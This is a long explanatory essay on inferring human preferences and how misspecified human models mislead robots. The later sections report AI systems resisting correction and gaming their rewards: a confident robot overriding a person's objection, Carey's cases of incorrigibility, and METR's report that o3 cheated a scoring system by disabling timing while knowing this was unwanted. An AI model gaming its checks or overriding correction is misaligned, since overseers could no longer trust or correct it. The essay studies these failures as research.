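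Another option is to give the system a list of known biases, but a system that assumes the wrong bias can do worse than one that assumes none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who allows a month for a paper that she thinks will take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A robot that accounted only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

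Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer a single principle called resource rationality, which treats many apparent mistakes as sensible uses of limited time and attention. A habit, for example, saves the effort of planning. The principle gives more weight to decisions people make after longer thought. It also makes the perverse planner implausible, because someone short of time wouldn't spend it working out how to get the least of what she wants. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, presents a system built along these lines. It models people as planning a little, acting, and planning again, which lets it infer a person's goal even when the plan fails.

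Armstrong and Mindermann had doubted that resource rationality could work in general. Explaining biases as good use of limited computation often means imagining an ancestral environment where they were useful, which assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim only that resource rationality "may" avoid the problem. Their approach assumes that people are trying to get what they want, which is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann had said that any solution would need one.

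With enough structure, an observer can even recover preferences exactly. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers people who make repeated yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a possible infection. The observer tries to infer how she weighs one type of mistake against the other. The paper gives conditions under which the observer can recover this weighting exactly, even if her decisions aren't optimal, and finds that more uncertain cases make it easier. A doctor who is sure of the diagnosis will make the same choice whatever her weighting is, so only doubtful cases reveal it. But the method assumes that her preferences take this one form.

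### Learning people's biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn both how a person plans and the person's reward function. They simulated 12 people moving around small grids with rewards on seven squares. One planned optimally, five had a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were versions of the first six with Boltzmann noise. A neural network learned how each one planned, and the researchers then used it to infer the rewards.

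Because of the theorem, they had to add assumptions. They assumed that each simulated person planned in the same way on every grid. One method also learned from 7,000 examples with known rewards. Another assumed that people are close to optimal, so it began with a network trained to plan optimally and adjusted it to fit the behaviour. The score is the share of the available reward that a robot would collect if it planned perfectly for the inferred rewards.

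| How the method treated the person's planning | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed it was optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed it was Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned it from examples with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it, starting from optimal planning | 86.4% |
| Learned it without either aid | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but only with help. Without help, the method did hardly better than if it had learned nothing about the rewards, yet it predicted behaviour better. For the optimal person, it predicted 72.4% of moves on new grids, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from optimal planning. This is the failure Christiano described, in which the more accurate model of behaviour is the worse guide to goals. The 2.6% was also identical for all 12 people, which suggests that the network put everything it learned into the planner and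 nothing into the rewards, much like the fixed habit in the doughnut table.

Shah and colleagues are also cautious about the versions that succeeded. When the person was optimal, replacing the neural network with an exact planner raised the score from about 87% to 98.1%, and they concluded that the network's inaccuracy hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. Their full results favour learning more than this conclusion suggests. The exact planner did very badly with some of the noisy people and averaged only 71.9% across all 12, well below the two successful learning methods.

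The experiment used simulated people, whose true rewards the researchers knew because they had written them. For real people, someone has to decide what counts as a known reward before the machine can learn from it, and that decision is another normative assumption. Real people may also have different biases in different tasks.

### Asking people what they want

The robot could also ask the woman outside the doughnut shop where she would like to eat. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a cooperative game in which the person knows the robot is learning from her. They showed that good solutions to this game include active teaching and communication, and can work better than having her act as if nobody were watching.

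Asking a person about her goals doesn't, in principle, escape the theorem. Christiano's table covers whatever she would do after any observation, including how she would answer any question. A robot still needs to assume something about how her goals produce her words. If she says "the café" and then buys a doughnut, it has to decide whether she meant it and then gave in, or just said what sounded healthy. She may also hide her goals, as the poker player certainly would from Bob if she were trying to lose.

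In practice, language helps a great deal in inferring people's goals, because people share strong assumptions about what words mean and when others are likely to be sincere. They also use words such as "gave in" and "regretted", which separate a person's goals from her mistakes. If people's judgements rest on shared normative assumptions, their writing probably contains many of those assumptions, and a language model could learn them from it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly suggest that language models approximate the meaning of concepts such as helpfulness and honesty, which preferences alone don't capture. They thought the language models of 2024 would represent people poorly on their own, and wanted to build this knowledge into more structured accounts of how people decide.

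Learning from human text would give a machine people's assumptions about human goals, including the ones they disagree about. A model trained on text by people who see every doughnut as a lapse of self-control would misread someone who simply likes doughnuts, and it could defend that misreading fluently and with good reasons.

### Giving up preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and reject satisfying a person's preferences as the goal of an AI system. They argue that people often construct preferences when they have to choose, and that for some choices they have no ranking of the options. Someone deciding between staying poor in a democracy and moving to a richer country without political freedom may have no preference and yet not be indifferent. A reward function has to rank the two anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should instead follow standards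 suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards.

This proposal would help with a danger that Armstrong and Mindermann identify. A robot that is confident the woman wants the café, and cares only about satisfying that preference, does best by taking the decision away from her, for example by blocking the door of the doughnut shop. Standards for an assistant could forbid this whether or not the robot is right about her. The robot could instead remind her that the café is two minutes away and leave the choice to her.

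A good assistant would still have to infer goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person it is meant to help. The assistant would also have to interpret its standards, as PocketOS found with its rule about destructive git commands. But less would depend on the inference. If the robot's standards require it to leave the choice to her, she gets an unwanted reminder when it guesses wrong about lunch.

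## How much harm does a slightly wrong model of people do?

Suppose a man watches television nine evenings out of ten and practises the guitar on the tenth. He enjoys television immediately, but would enjoy the benefits of practice only after some months, and he never thinks that far ahead. A robot that assumes he is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 infers from the 9 to 1 odds that the guitar is worth about 2.2 points less to him than television, because the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. But he never compared television with being able to play the guitar. He could value being able to play far more and still spend his evenings the same way.

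More data makes this worse. After ten evenings, an approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.1 to 4.3 points. After a thousand evenings with the same proportion of television, it runs from 2.0 to 2.4, so the robot is much surer of a number unrelated to how much he values the guitar. Checking its predictions wouldn't expose the error, because it expects him to watch television on 90% of evenings and he does.

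A wrong value of β would do less damage here than the false assumption that he weighed up both options, which can reverse the ranking. With β = 2, the robot would estimate the difference at 1.1 points instead of 2.2, but it would still rank television first.

### Options the person never had

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied cases where a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing between. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts because the flashy packet is the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger packet beside it will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and wants to pay more for fewer peanuts.

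One experiment measured the harm from a slightly wrong model of people by simulating people crossing four grids that contained lava. Each simulated person took the best route on a list of options. A robot used that route to infer how much the person minded lava and long walks, but it assumed the person was choosing from a different list. In the table, regret is how much less reward the robot earned than a robot with the right list, averaged over 24 cases per row. A negative number means the wrong list happened to help.

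| Options on the robot's list | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's options, plus others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's options, plus others | Yes | 0.00 |
| All of the person's options, plus others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of the person's options, plus others | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong list often made no difference to what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7 points.

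Suppose a woman has only two routes to choose from, both bad, and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot doesn't know about the other bad route, and thinks she could have taken several shorter routes with less lava. Her route is the worst of the options the robot considers, so it concludes that she likes lava and long walks, which is the opposite of the truth.

Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err towards a long list, which is more likely to include the bad options that she turned down. This wouldn't help the shopper, because her robot's list was already too long. They also point out that a person sometimes does something that isn't on the robot's list. The robot can then detect that its list is wrong and fall back on a safe default.

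### People who act and people who teach

A robot can also be wrong about why someone is acting as they are. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish people who simply pursue their goal from people who are trying to show the robot what the goal is. Suppose a robot thinks walking on the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and then sees a woman take the pavement. If she is just going home, she would take the pavement half the time even if the grass were allowed, so the robot's confidence that it is forbidden should rise to 67%. If she is teaching, she would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so the robot can be certain that it isn't. A robot that thinks she is teaching when she is just going home will therefore be certain when it should be only 67% confident.

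Milli and Dragan proved that, in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff, mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching does at least as much harm as mistaking teaching for ordinary behaviour. A robot that expects ordinary behaviour does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who is just acting, because the teacher has adapted her behaviour to help it. With someone who is just acting, no robot does better than one that expects ordinary behaviour.

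They then tested both assumptions on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Participants moved around grids with tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants scored points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn whatever the learner scored afterwards. The robot had to work out from each route which colours were dangerous.

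The robot that assumed people were just acting was more accurate with both groups. Its lead with the people who were teaching was small enough to be due to chance, but in theory it should have done worse with them. One reason it didn't is that the model of a teacher was the better description of only 70% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%. That robot would still have been ahead, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

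The model of teaching was better than the model of ordinary behaviour at predicting what the teachers did, but the robot that used it was no better at inferring the reward. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with an example of nine people, each observed once, who each have one of two goals. One model gets the frequency of every action exactly right. Another gets some frequencies wrong and gives the nine observations only a quarter of the probability that the first does. But with the less accurate model, the robot gives a 14.8% probability to the correct goals for all nine people, compared with 12.5% with the accurate one. This is because the robot wrongly assumes that both goals are equally common, when one is twice as common in the data, and the less accurate model's error happens to cancel that mistake. Improving one part of a robot's model of people can therefore make its conclusions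 worse if another part is still wrong.

### Known and unknown biases

A robot that correctly modelled the man with the guitar as short-sighted wouldn't conclude that he disliked playing. It would treat how he spent his evenings as no evidence either way, and might ask him. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much this kind of knowledge helps. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events, then had a robot infer their rewards.

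When the robot modelled people with these biases as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. With the correct model of the bias, it could learn more from them than from a perfectly rational person.

A driving simulation shows why. The simulated driver had one of four sets of preferences, and a robot had to infer which set from his driving. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever his preferences were, so the robot got less than 1% of the information it needed to identify those preferences. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if he cared a lot about speed and merged otherwise, which gave the robot about half the information it needed.

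In many of the simulations, assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength still gave much better results than the Boltzmann-rational model. So did assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness. For example, the robot might assume that a person gradually discounts the future when he actually ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps. This is encouraging because designers are more likely to know that people are short-sighted than by how much. But most of the simulated worlds were tiny, and each simulated person had only one bias, whereas real people have many at once.

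### When a small error stays small

These experiments tested errors the researchers had picked. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked more generally whether a nearly correct model of a person always leads to a nearly correct estimate of what she wants.

They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts she would do given her true rewards, which is zero when the two match. Suppose playing the guitar is actually worth 1 point more to the man than watching television. The Boltzmann-rational model then predicts that he will watch television on 27% of evenings, but he watches it on 90%, so the divergence is 0.89. By this measure, the robot's model of him is badly wrong. It seemed to predict him perfectly only because the robot had adjusted the rewards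 to fit his behavior.

They show that a tiny error in the model can still cause a huge error in the inferred reward. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, they construct a hypothetical person who differs from the model by as little as you like. The squared error in that person's inferred reward is more than half the largest that the range of possible rewards allows.

In their illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and her reward function determines whether she prefers low or high numbers. She behaves as the model predicts, except that if she prefers low numbers, she is also enormously attracted to a tiny range around 1. The range is so narrow that the model is almost right about her. But if the robot only sees her pick 1, it concludes that she prefers high numbers.

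Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to sit at exactly the actions that the robot observes. Their positive result gives conditions under which the error stays under control:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[D_KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

The left side measures the average squared difference between the inferred reward parameters θ̃ and the true ones θ*. The right side measures the divergence between the person's behaviour π* and the model π̃, averaged over the situations she actually encounters. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

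The result assumes that a single set of reward parameters fits the person's behaviour best. It also assumes strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the reward parameters change, by at least an amount set by *c*. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Hong and colleagues found a three-by-three grid where this fails. Going up from the centre is the best move when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

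The man with the guitar breaks both assumptions. He would spend his evenings the same way whatever the guitar was worth to him, so his behaviour isn't evidence for one value over another, and its probability doesn't curve as the guitar's value changes. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover someone who has completely overlooked an option, though it can cover someone who gives the future too little weight.

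Even then the limit may be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues show that if the robot assumes a discount factor γ̃ and the person's is γ*, the divergence is at most

2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest possible reward. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 point, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to about 67. The robot's model of the man with the guitar was badly wrong with a divergence of only 0.89, so a limit of 67 rules out very little.

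The experiments are more reassuring than the formula. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated chance in three grid worlds, and people with a faulty sense of physics in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. When the model of the person was slightly wrong, the inferred reward was only slightly wrong. The researchers also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these players, then gave the robot a series of models that mixed this policy with near-perfect play. The more closely the model matched the imitation policy, the better the robot estimated where the players were trying to land.

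This test was easier than most real cases because the robot had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, and because each improvement moved the model straight towards the human policy. A real improvement might correct one error and leave another, as in Milli and Dragan's example of the nine observations. The theorem's upper limit on the error falls as the model improves, but the error itself may not fall every time.

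### Why another analysis is so much more pessimistic

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors each standard human model can tolerate. A robot that assumes people are perfectly optimal can tolerate none. The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates much more error. It leads to the best plan as long as, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other and has some chance of taking each of the others, however her mistakes are distributed. The man with the guitar doesn't meet this condition if playing is worth more to him, because he usually takes the worse option.

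If the robot needs to rank all plans correctly, not just find the best one, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates only a wrong β. Neither model tolerates a wrong discount factor, though the 2022 paper did not rule out that a nearly correct one would give nearly correct results.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that a small error in a model of a person can lead to a large error in the reward function inferred from their behavior. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every policy in the same order. Any error in the discount factor or in what the person's actions lead to, however small, can produce a distance of about 0.5, which they describe as very large.

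A small error about how much someone discounts the future can become a large error about what she wants. Suppose a reward function gives a woman 980 points for entering a spare room and takes away 1,000 when she leaves it one step later. If her discount factor is 0.98 per step, the later loss counts as 980 and the two cancel. A robot that assumes 0.98 therefore can't tell from her behaviour whether her rewards include this pair. If it adopts a reward function that includes them, and her discount factor is really 0.99, the loss counts as 990 and a visit to the room loses her 10 points. That could easily outweigh everything she does care about. If the two discount factors were closer together, a bigger bonus and a bigger penalty would have the same effect.

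Skalse and Abate also prove that the Boltzmann-rational model can't guarantee a good result if the observed behaviour contains even a small error. With β = 1, a woman who prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 points picks tea 50.25% of the time. If she preferred coffee by the same amount, she would pick tea 49.75% of the time, so a shift of half a percentage point in her behaviour is enough to reverse the robot's conclusion.

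The tea drinker also shows why the two groups reach such different conclusions. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward parameters, and by that measure +0.01 and −0.01 are very close. Skalse and Abate ask whether the ranking is right, and here it is exactly backwards. They argue that their measure is better because it is small only when it would be safe to act on the inferred reward. Conversely, rewards of 1 and 100 for tea are far apart as parameters but lead to the same choice between tea and nothing. Still, a robot that makes this woman coffee has done her almost no harm.

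The groups also seek different guarantees. Hong and colleagues bound the average error for one person with one true reward function, and assume away the problem that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that holds for every reward function a person might have, including strange ones with huge rewards and penalties that nearly cancel out. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses both the ambiguity between reward functions and the effect of a wrong model of the person.

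Both sets of theorems can therefore be true. Hong and colleagues' result is more relevant when designers know most of the reward function and the robot has to fill in one or two numbers, such as the position of a landing pad. When a robot has to learn from scratch what somebody values, designers can't rule out the strange reward functions, and the pessimistic result applies. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set would still have to contain the true reward function. Neither group shows how often the bad cases occur with real people.

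### Why an uncertain robot accepts correction

So far the harm has been a false belief about what someone wants. The harm becomes more serious if the robot uses this belief to decide whether to listen to the person.

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a cooperative game that is now usually called an assistance game. Milli and Dragan explain that the robot has a reason to learn from the person because only she knows the reward they share. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a similar game to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to stop it.

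U is the plan's value to the person. If she always stops bad plans and allows good ones, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)] to the robot, while deciding for itself is worth max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her. The robot, which has no built-in wish to obey, waits because her decision contains information it lacks.

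Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to cancel the man's guitar lessons. Cancelling them is worth 2 points to him if he doesn't want to play, because it saves money, and −6 if he does. The table shows the expected value of each choice, depending on how sure the robot is that he doesn't want to play and how often he makes the wrong decision.

| Robot's confidence that he doesn't want to play | Cancel without asking | Let him decide, if he never errs | Let him decide, if he errs 10% of the time |
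|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.32 |
| 99.9% | 1.99 | 2.00 | 1.80 |

At 80% confidence, the robot does better to let him decide, even if he sometimes makes mistakes. At 99.9%, it would lose more from his mistakes than it would gain from his information, so it cancels the lessons without asking. With these numbers, it stops deferring to him once its confidence passes 96.4%.

If the robot's confidence is justified, he should want this, because a person about to make a mistake may benefit from a robot that knows better. But a wrong human model can quickly push the robot's confidence past 96.4%. Suppose the robot starts at even odds on whether the guitar is worth 2.2 points less to him than television or 2.2 points more. Under the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, each evening he watches television multiplies the odds that the guitar is worth less by 9. After two evenings, the robot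 is 98.8% sure that he doesn't want to play.

After ten evenings, nine of them with television, the odds are about 43 million to one. If he now objects to losing his lessons, the robot counts his objection as evidence. But it thinks he gets such decisions wrong 10% of the time, so each objection only divides the odds by 9. He would have to object seven times in a row before the robot let him decide.

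*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can do better than one that follows every order. The robot does worse, however, when its model leaves out things that people care about or misjudges how rational they are. In an assistance game, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the robot's incentive to accept correction depends on the same model that the correction is supposed to fix. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) constructs cases in which an error in the robot's reward model removes its reason to obey a shutdown command.

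### Repairs

Some repairs aim to make the robot detect that its model is wrong. The method Fisac and colleagues used for the quadcopter lowers the robot's confidence in its model when a person does something unexpected. This doesn't help in the guitar example, because the man does what the robot predicts. His objection to losing the lessons would count as unexpected only if the robot treated it as a test of its whole model rather than as one more noisy observation.

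Other repairs build more uncertainty into the model itself. The robot could include the possibility that he is short-sighted or never considered the guitar. Observing his evenings would then no longer push it towards certainty, and it would have a reason to ask him. This approach follows from the work on known biases and missing options, and it works for any error the designers have thought of. Skalse and Abate also suggest combining observed behaviour with other data, and using planning methods that allow for a mistaken reward function.

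The remaining proposals limit what the robot may do with its conclusions. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers have checked, so that it still works when the rest of the model is wrong.

The table shows roughly when such a rule is worth having. If the man really doesn't want to play, letting him decide loses 0.2 points on average, because he sometimes keeps lessons he doesn't want. If he does want to play, it gains 5.4 points. The rule is therefore better whenever the chance that he wants to play is above 3.6%. The robot puts this chance at one in 43 million, but it assumes that the Boltzmann-rational model is right about him. The robot's designers know that people are often short-sighted, and could reasonably put the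 chance well above 3.6%.

The rule would also have to require the robot to tell him about the plan early enough for him to object. Otherwise, the robot could cancel the lessons while he was asleep.

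## How does misreading differ from specification gaming?

The robot that cancelled the guitar lessons had the right objective, to serve the man's preferences, but a false belief about what he preferred. A robot with accurate beliefs could do just as much harm if it had the wrong objective. To tell these failures apart, it helps to ask whether the system would act as intended if someone corrected only its beliefs, and whether it would if someone corrected only its objective.

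The first question changes only the belief state *b* in the formula for choosing an action, replacing it with an accurate one. The second changes only the reward R, replacing it with the reward the designers intended. If the reward depends on what a person wants (θ), a mistake about her wishes is a false belief. If the system instead maximises a written score, θ does not appear in the formula, so better information about her does not change what the system does.

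| Failure | Example | Would accurate beliefs fix it? | Would the intended objective fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | A robot bins a jigsaw it takes for rubbish | Yes | No, it already had the right one |
| Reward misspecification | A simulated hand only appears to grasp a ball, and a rater approves | No | Yes |
| Specification gaming | A boat circles for points and never finishes the race | No | Yes |
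| Goal misgeneralisation | A game agent runs past a coin to the end of the level | No | Yes, but the fault is in the goal it learned, since the score was right |

Reward misspecification and specification gaming get the same answers because an agent that games its score is often exploiting a mistake in it.

Sometimes correcting either the belief or the penalty would be enough. Suppose the loss of the jigsaw should count as 100 points, but the robot counts it as 20 and is 97% sure the pile is rubbish. It bins the pile. If it recognised the pile as a puzzle, it would leave it. If it had the right penalty, binning the pile would be worth 0.97 − 0.03 × 100 = −2.03 points, so it would also leave it. In other cases, one correction fixes only part of the problem. If the PocketOS agent had known that the volume held live data, it would probably have spared it, but it might still have deleted something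 else without being asked.

### The boat, the hand and the coin

The boat example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but on average it scored about 20% higher than human players.

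This agent had no false belief that would explain its behaviour. It also had no concept of a race, so it couldn't have known that anyone would object.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the simulated hand, which comes from joint work with DeepMind. The agent learned its reward function from a person's choices between pairs of short video clips. This worked well for teaching a backflip, with about 900 choices. But when the task was to grasp an object, the agent put the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it.

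In this case, the rater held the false belief. She thought the hand was holding the ball, so her choices produced a reward function for looking as if it was, and the agent maximised that function. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. This corrected the raters' beliefs, and with them the learned objective, without anyone having to tell the agent anything. The agent didn't need to know that a rater existed, and neither did the agents that hid error messages in Lang and colleagues' analysis.

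In the third case the score was correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts on the left and gets past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

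They define goal misgeneralisation as low reward in a new environment combined with behaviour that still looks goal-directed. Formally, if τ is a record of what the agent did, the condition is that on average

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

where p_agt is the probability of that record if it came from an agent pursuing some reward, and p_dev is its probability if it came from a policy with no goal. An agent that just fell into the first pit would fail this condition, because its problem would be a lack of skill.

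The problem was much rarer when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that agents also learned to go for the coin anywhere if it appeared at random within the last fifth of the level during training. Success rates should be compared with a baseline, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

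Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all, so it may be wrong to say that the agent saw the coin and didn't want it. If so, the agent has no belief about the coin to correct, and training with coins in varied places would have to change both what it perceives and what it pursues. They also let the agent ask a supervisor for help. Help consistently improved its performance, but when its internal state determined when to ask, it asked only after it had made a mistake.

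Belief and goal are even harder to tell apart in another of Langosco and colleagues' games, where an agent collects keys and earns points for opening chests with them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. In the test the ratio was reversed, and the agent usually gathered every key before opening the remaining chests. It may have learned to value keys for their own sake, as the researchers describe it, or it may have been acting on an outdated assumption that keys are scarce. The two-question test would separate these explanations if someone could tell the agent how many keys there were, but a small neural network may have no separate place to store that fact.

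### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers can correct a score only after they notice what is wrong with it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should allow for mistakes in the score. The robot treats the score as evidence of what the designer meant in the situations she had in mind, and stays uncertain about what she would want elsewhere. The paper compares this to ordinary conversation, in which "some of the apples are red" usually implies that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

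Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote for features such as grass, w* the weights she intended, and M̃ the environment she had in mind. The robot assumes that

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w*ᵀφ(ξ)])

where ξ is a route through the environment, φ(ξ) counts its features, such as squares of grass crossed, and the average is over the routes a robot following w̃ would take in M̃. So w*ᵀφ(ξ) is what a route is really worth to her. This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, with a written reward function as the choice. The designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour, by her own standards, in the environment she considered. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w*, as in other reward inference, but the exact calculation needs a plan for every reward function she could have written, which is far too much work. One approximation has the robot work out how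 it would behave in M̃ under the written reward, then treat that behaviour as β demonstrations by an expert.

In the main example, a robot has to reach a target. The designer expects grass and dirt, so she rewards reaching the target quickly and penalises crossing grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward gives it no weight.

Suppose a dirt path to the target on her map is worth 8 points to her. A shortcut across the grass is worth 9 if she doesn't mind the grass and 5 if she does. The robot starts at even odds on whether she minds, takes β = 1, and assumes she chose between a reward that sends it along the dirt and one that sends it across the grass. If she minds the grass, she chooses the dirt reward with probability e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁵), or 95%. If she doesn't, she chooses it with probability e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁹), or 27%. She chose the dirt reward, so the robot's confidence that she minds the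 grass rises from 50% to 78%.

The same reasoning gives a different result for lava. Her map had no lava, so the robot would have taken the same route whatever weight she gave lava. A weight of zero is equally likely whether she hates lava, likes it or doesn't care, so the robot learns nothing about her preference from that weight.

Now the robot encounters lava on a new map. The direct route crosses one square of lava and is otherwise worth 9 points, while the way round is worth 7. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to true lava weights of −100, 0 and +100. A robot that takes the written reward literally goes straight through, and so does one that averages over its uncertainty, because the three weights average zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot score each route by its lowest value under any plausible reward. The direct route scores 9 − 100 = −91 and the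 way round scores 7, so the robot goes round.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in simulated grid worlds where about 5% of the squares in the new maps were lava. Robots using the method entered lava in fewer runs than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and only raw sensor readings for each square. The method also helped with a simple form of reward hacking, in which two sensors agreed in training but one later mistook lava for the target. The robot allowed for the possibility that the designer might have meant either sensor's reading, so it went to the square where both agreed.

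All the methods did much worse when the robot classified each square as grass, dirt or target before applying the reward. The classifier had no category for lava and had a good chance of labelling at least one lava square as the target. Uncertainty about the reward is of limited use when the robot treats a wrong label as certain.

### What interpretation can't repair

Inverse reward design turns part of reward misspecification into a problem of interpretation. A robot that uses it no longer treats the written score as its objective, so if the designer left out a penalty for lava, the robot is uncertain what she wants it to do about lava. Asking her would be enough to fix this, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such questions to be an important next step. Until she answers, a robot that judges every route by its worst case will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava.

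The boat shows a deeper limit of the method, which assumes that the written reward led to roughly good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind. If the robot takes that environment to be the CoastRunners course itself, where circling in the lagoon scores highest, it should infer that OpenAI probably wanted circling. To infer the right goal, it would need information about the races the designers were imagining, in which points and winning go together, and they may not have written that down. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes this problem easier by having designers write a separate reward for each environment. The robot then combines these rewards as separate pieces of evidence about what the designers want.

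The true reward also has to be among those the robot considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) used rewards that add up weighted features. They note that if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no such sum would represent what the designer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) drops this restriction on the form of the true reward, but it still needs a prior over the possibilities. The 2017 method also treats the designer's errors as random. If designers regularly forget the same kind of thing, the robot has a misspecified model of its designer, with the same risks as a misspecified model of its user.

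Inverse reward design has nothing to correct in CoinRun, because the score was exactly what the designers meant. It also can't help with a system that already represents its designers' intent accurately but doesn't act on it.

### Models that know the solution is unwanted

Unlike the boat agent, which knew nothing about races, language models know a great deal about what programmers want from code. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI agents, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics card. o3's program looked up the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and returned it. The program also disabled part of the timing, so it appeared almost infinitely fast.

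METR then asked o3 whether this plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" in all 10 attempts. On some other tasks where it had cheated, it reliably answered that its actions matched what users wanted.

o3 gave these answers afterwards, like Cursor's apology for deleting the database, so they don't show what o3 took into account when it acted. The reasoning o3 produced before acting is better evidence. OpenAI ran an automated check, designed by METR, on 2,752 of METR's past queries. METR read the reasoning it flagged and found deliberate plans to exploit the scoring. But a model can know it is using an exploit and still think exploits are allowed. METR raises the possibility that models treat such tasks as games in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

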